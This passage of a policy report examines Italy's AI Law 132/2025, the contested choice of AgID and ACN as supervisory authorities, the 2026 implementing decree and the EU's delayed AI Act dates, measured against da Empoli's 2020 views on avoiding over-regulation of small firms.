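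The delays he complained of in 2020 have continued. Eighteen months passed between Meloni's announcement of the €1 billion and the law that authorised it. At the June 2025 conference, Laura Cavandoli, an MP for the League, part of the governing coalition, admitted that Parliament was slow and struggling to keep up with events. By then, Mollicone had presented a separate bill to give small firms vouchers to help pay for AI software and training. This is much closer to what da Empoli was asking for than the purchase of shares. Money for such measures may now be harder to find, because Italy had only until 31 August 2026 to meet the targets of its recovery plan.

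## His view of the 2025 AI law and of AgID and ACN as authorities

Da Empoli gave the Senate his views on AI regulation in July 2020, nine months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act and five years before Italy passed its own law. According to the transcript published by the Senato della Repubblica, he was commenting on the Commission's white paper and wanted clear rules that avoided over-regulation, particularly of small firms. He accepted that products containing AI need particular care, but warned that imposing far more intrusive rules and heavier duties on them than on other products would discourage firms from adopting AI.

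He supported the Commission's plan to regulate AI applications by level of risk, but he objected to a clause under which an application could become "high-risk" in exceptional circumstances even if nobody had classified it that way beforehand. He found this ambiguous and wanted a narrower definition. The final AI Act deals with most of that problem, because it lists the high-risk uses in an annex and the Commission can add to them only under set criteria.

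By 2023 ChatGPT had raised a new difficulty for the draft Act, which regulated uses of AI, because a model like GPT-4 can serve almost any use, high-risk or not. Da Empoli told Bocconi University that regulating such models too rigidly would slow innovation and damage EU companies in international markets. He contrasted the EU's approach with that of the United States, which was relying on executive orders and talks with companies. He also partly excused the EU, saying that member states guard industrial policy so fiercely that the EU finds it easier to write rules than to support industry.

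The American approach he described did not last, since President Trump revoked the main executive order on AI in January 2025. The EU did add duties for general-purpose models, but only the most powerful models face the most demanding duties, such as testing for serious risks. The Commission enforces these duties, so his 2023 warning has little bearing on the Italian law.

Da Empoli has made no known public statement on the bill, Law 132/2025 or the choice of AgID and ACN as authorities. His 2020 conditions are still useful for examining the law, but conclusions drawn from them should not be attributed to him.

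### What Law 132/2025 contains

The government presented the bill to the Senate on 20 May 2024, according to the research service of the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate first passed it in March 2025. The Chamber amended it and approved it in June by 136 votes to 94, with five abstentions, and the Senate gave its final approval on 17 September. The Partito Democratico objected to the bill over the lack of money, the protection of workers and the security of sensitive data.

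Much of the law consists of principles. Article 1 of *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) promotes the correct, transparent and responsible use of AI, with people at the centre, and covers research, development and adoption.

The rules for particular fields are more concrete. Doctors and judges must make the final decision themselves. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work, and must tell clients about it. Employers must tell workers about AI used to manage or monitor them. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI.

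The law also creates a criminal offence for deepfakes. Anyone who harms a person by spreading images, video or audio of them that AI has faked or altered, without their consent and in a way that could deceive others, risks one to five years in prison. Other provisions raise the penalties for manipulating markets with AI and extend copyright offences.

Article 3(5) of the law comes closest to da Empoli's concern about over-regulation. *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, by the Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio, explains that the Italian law adds no obligations to those of the EU. The Senate inserted the clause during its first reading, and the technology industry association Anitec-Assinform welcomed it in its *Audizione informale presso le Commissioni riunite*. However, the clause refers only to the AI Act's duties for AI systems and general-purpose models. Italian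 law still imposes other duties, such as requiring accountants to tell clients about using a chatbot.

Parliament delegated much of the detail to the government, which can issue decrees with the force of law within limits Parliament has set. Article 24 gave the government twelve months from 10 October 2025 to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, including the rules on AgID's and ACN's powers to inspect and fine companies.

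### Who supervises what

Article 20 makes AgID and ACN the national AI authorities. In *Italy steps up efforts on the AI Act*, P.Sol. sums up AgID's task as certifying who is authorised to certify. ACN supervises the AI systems. Both agencies are also responsible for promoting AI, AgID in general and ACN in cybersecurity. They jointly run the regulatory sandboxes.

Several other authorities keep part of the work. The most detailed account is in the Governo italiano's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft decree on the authorities' powers. It divides the work as follows:

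| Authority | Responsibility under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| AgID | Organisations that assess high-risk systems |
| ACN | AI systems in general, except those below |
| Bank of Italy | Systems that financial firms use to judge whether a customer is creditworthy |
| Ivass, the insurance supervisor | Systems that insurers use to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance |
| Data protection authority | High-risk systems for policing, border control, justice and democratic processes |

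The draft also names Consob, the financial markets regulator, as a market surveillance authority. For now Consob seems to have nothing to supervise in that role, because the high-risk financial systems on the EU's current list are assigned to the Bank of Italy and Ivass.

The communications authority, Agcom, has no general role under the AI Act but keeps its existing powers. In the Senato della Repubblica's record of the debate on final approval, the description of Article 20 mentioned Agcom's role as coordinator of digital services, which includes supervising online platforms in Italy under separate EU rules. A deepfake on a social network could therefore involve Agcom because of the platform, the data protection authority because of the victim's personal data, and ACN because of the AI system that produced the deepfake.

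### The dispute over the two agencies

The government defends its choice mainly by citing the agencies' expertise. Undersecretary Butti told Astorri that the government had made a political decision to appoint two agencies within the prime minister's office that had specific skills. AgID was already helping public bodies use AI, and ACN was already working on cybersecurity. He said Spain had done something similar but had created a new agency.

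Using existing agencies should be quicker than building a new one, although Butti did not say so in the interview. So far it seems to have saved only a little time. The AI Act required member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and Italy's law took effect more than two months after that. The government approved a first draft of the decree on their powers only in June 2026.

In an interview reported by Bertuzzi (2024), AgID's director, Mario Nobile, said he wanted regulation that actively promotes the use of AI in industry, which would suit anyone who puts adoption first. He also wanted objective indicators, so that authorities across the EU would apply the Act in the same way. At the time AgID looked likely to be one of Europe's most prominent enforcers of the Act, but under the final law ACN does most of the enforcement.

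Critics object that both agencies are too close to the government. In September 2024, Democratic Party senators proposed a new body instead, in the bill *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024). It would have covered AI as well as neurotechnologies, which record or influence brain activity. A coalition of civil society groups, including the digital rights organisation Hermes Center, has also called for an independent authority.

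Teresa Numerico, who teaches philosophy of technology at Roma Tre, told the Chamber that AgID and ACN lack the autonomy from government that the AI Act requires (Numerico 2026, *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*). She also thought complex procedures and inadequate funding could make them slow and expose them to disputes. Lattanzi (2026), writing in the legal journal *Questione Giustizia*, reports the view that the Italian law's governance choices do not comply with the AI Act, and treats this as an obstacle to coherent supervision.

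The government called AgID and ACN "two independent authorities" in papers on the bill published by the Italian Parliament. Butti, also speaking for the government, described them more accurately as agencies within the prime minister's office.

It is harder to decide whether this breaks the AI Act. The Act requires less independence than EU data protection law, which requires "complete independence" and forbids members of the authority to take instructions from anyone. An agency that answers to the prime minister could satisfy the AI Act if the government does not interfere in individual cases in practice, though an outsider would have trouble checking this.

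The Act sets a higher standard for the authorities that supervise AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. A member state must use its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. The draft decree gives this work to Italy's data protection authority, which resolves the critics' strongest legal objection.

But it leaves other sensitive cases with ACN. For example, a ministry might use AI to decide who qualifies for a welfare benefit. This is a high-risk use under the Act, and it falls to ACN because it is not on the lists of the financial or data protection authorities. An agency under the prime minister would then have to investigate, and perhaps embarrass, one of the prime minister's own ministries. ACN's technical skill does not solve this problem. A company that sells AI to other companies has much less reason to worry about political pressure on its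 supervisor.

The European Commission also had doubts about the bill and sent Italy a detailed opinion on it. Burelli explains that the Commission must issue such an opinion when it doubts that a draft national rule is compatible with EU law. The existence of the opinion does not by itself show that the choice of agencies was among the Commission's concerns.

The two established authorities asked for different roles. In March 2024 the data protection authority wrote to Parliament and the government that it had the competence and independence needed to apply the AI Act in Italy. Agcom's president, Giacomo Lasorella, told the Chamber that he was not claiming general responsibility for AI, according to the summary in AssoSoftware's *Audizione del 6 maggio 2025* (2025). He argued that the authorities need a way to work together because AI affects many matters Agcom already helps to govern. The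 final law is closer to Agcom's request, since it preserves the powers of both authorities but gives neither the general role.

### A small manufacturer as a test

If a firm with 30 workers and €5 million in annual revenue makes cutting machines for the packaging industry and adds a camera with AI, the consequences for the firm depend on what the camera does.

If the camera only looks for badly printed labels, the machine will normally not be high-risk, and the AI adds very little to the firm's legal duties. If it stops the blade when a worker's hand comes near, the camera is a safety component. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, it is high-risk when EU product rules also require an outside body to assess the machine. The firm must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including risk management and automatic record-keeping.

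This is a fairly good result by da Empoli's 2020 standard. A machine does not face heavy duties merely because it contains AI. The hand-detecting version costs more to bring to market than a similar machine with a simple mechanical guard, but someone could lose a finger if the camera makes an error. He accepted special care in this kind of case.

The possible fines are also less alarming for a small firm than the headline figures. P.Sol. gives the maximum as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but this applies to banned practices. For breaches of the high-risk requirements, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, and for small and medium-sized firms the Act takes the lower of the two amounts. This manufacturer could be fined at most €150,000, which would hurt but probably not close the firm.

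Supervision is less clear. ACN is responsible for the AI, but machinery already has its own supervisors, mainly the business and labour ministries. Article 8 of the Italian government's draft requires ACN and the product authorities to supervise jointly. A product authority that finds AI in a machine must inform ACN. ACN can also call on the product authorities' local offices, the customs agency and the financial police (Guardia di Finanza).

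Joint inspections could spare the manufacturer two separate visits, but the two authorities might disagree about the same camera. The business ministry then calls them to a technical meeting to settle who is responsible. For machinery, the ministry may itself be a party to the disagreement, so it is an odd choice for this role.

The firm would normally deal directly with AgID only if it joined a sandbox. The AI Act gives small firms priority access to sandboxes, usually free of charge. For a manufacturer without a legal department, this access may be more useful than another exemption.

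Under Article 3(5), Law 132/2025 adds no product duties for the camera. The draft decree would add duties for employers, including the factory that buys the machine. P.Sol. reports that employers would have to include AI systems in the workplace risk assessment that safety law already requires. A dismissal decided solely by an AI system would be void. A factory already has to assess the risks of a cutting machine, so the camera should not add much work. For a small office that uses a chatbot to write letters, the burden depends on the duty's final wording. The main Italian additions therefore fall on firms that use AI, the firms da Empoli most wants to encourage.

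### The implementing decree and the EU's new dates

The government gave the decree preliminary approval on 10 June 2026, along with another on police use of biometrics such as facial recognition. The decree on the authorities has 51 articles and also covers schools, health care, employment and the professions. ACN and the other market surveillance authorities could demand information from companies and inspect them remotely or on site, without warning if necessary.

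The government sent the draft decree to Parliament on 3 July and asked for urgent treatment, even though several required opinions were missing, including those of AgID and ACN, the agencies whose powers the decree defines. The Conferenza Unificata, which brings together national, regional and local government, gave its opinion on 20 July in *Parere, ai sensi dell'articolo 24, comma 1, della legge 23 settembre 2025* (2026). The data protection authority, Garante Privacy (2026), gave its on 29 July.

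On the same day, the Chamber's transport and industry committees gave a favourable opinion with observations, according to Ance's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Ance, the builders' association, had told the committees a week earlier that small and medium-sized firms needed practical tools. Ance reports that the committees took up several of its points, and the headline mentions more attention for small firms and for digital innovation hubs. Da Empoli's case for local hubs had been more about adoption than compliance with the law.

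Parliament gave the government twelve months, until 10 October 2026, to adopt the decree, and it is not clear whether the government met that deadline. Until a final version is in force, AgID and ACN are named as authorities and have general tasks, but companies lack detailed Italian procedures for inspections and fines.

The EU's AI Act originally applied most high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying both dates as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The rules would instead start no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, according to the slides in *Audizione del Direttore generale* (2026). The Commission wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards and guidance, so that firms would know how to comply.

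P.Sol. points out that several parts of the Italian decrees refer to these high-risk rules, so Italy may have to amend the decrees before they are fully in operation. The government presents Italy as the first member state with a complete framework for applying the Act, but being early is less useful if the Act's rules are still changing. A delay would give the maker of the cutting machine up to another year to prepare, but the maker would have to design the camera without knowing exactly which requirements will apply when the machine goes on sale.
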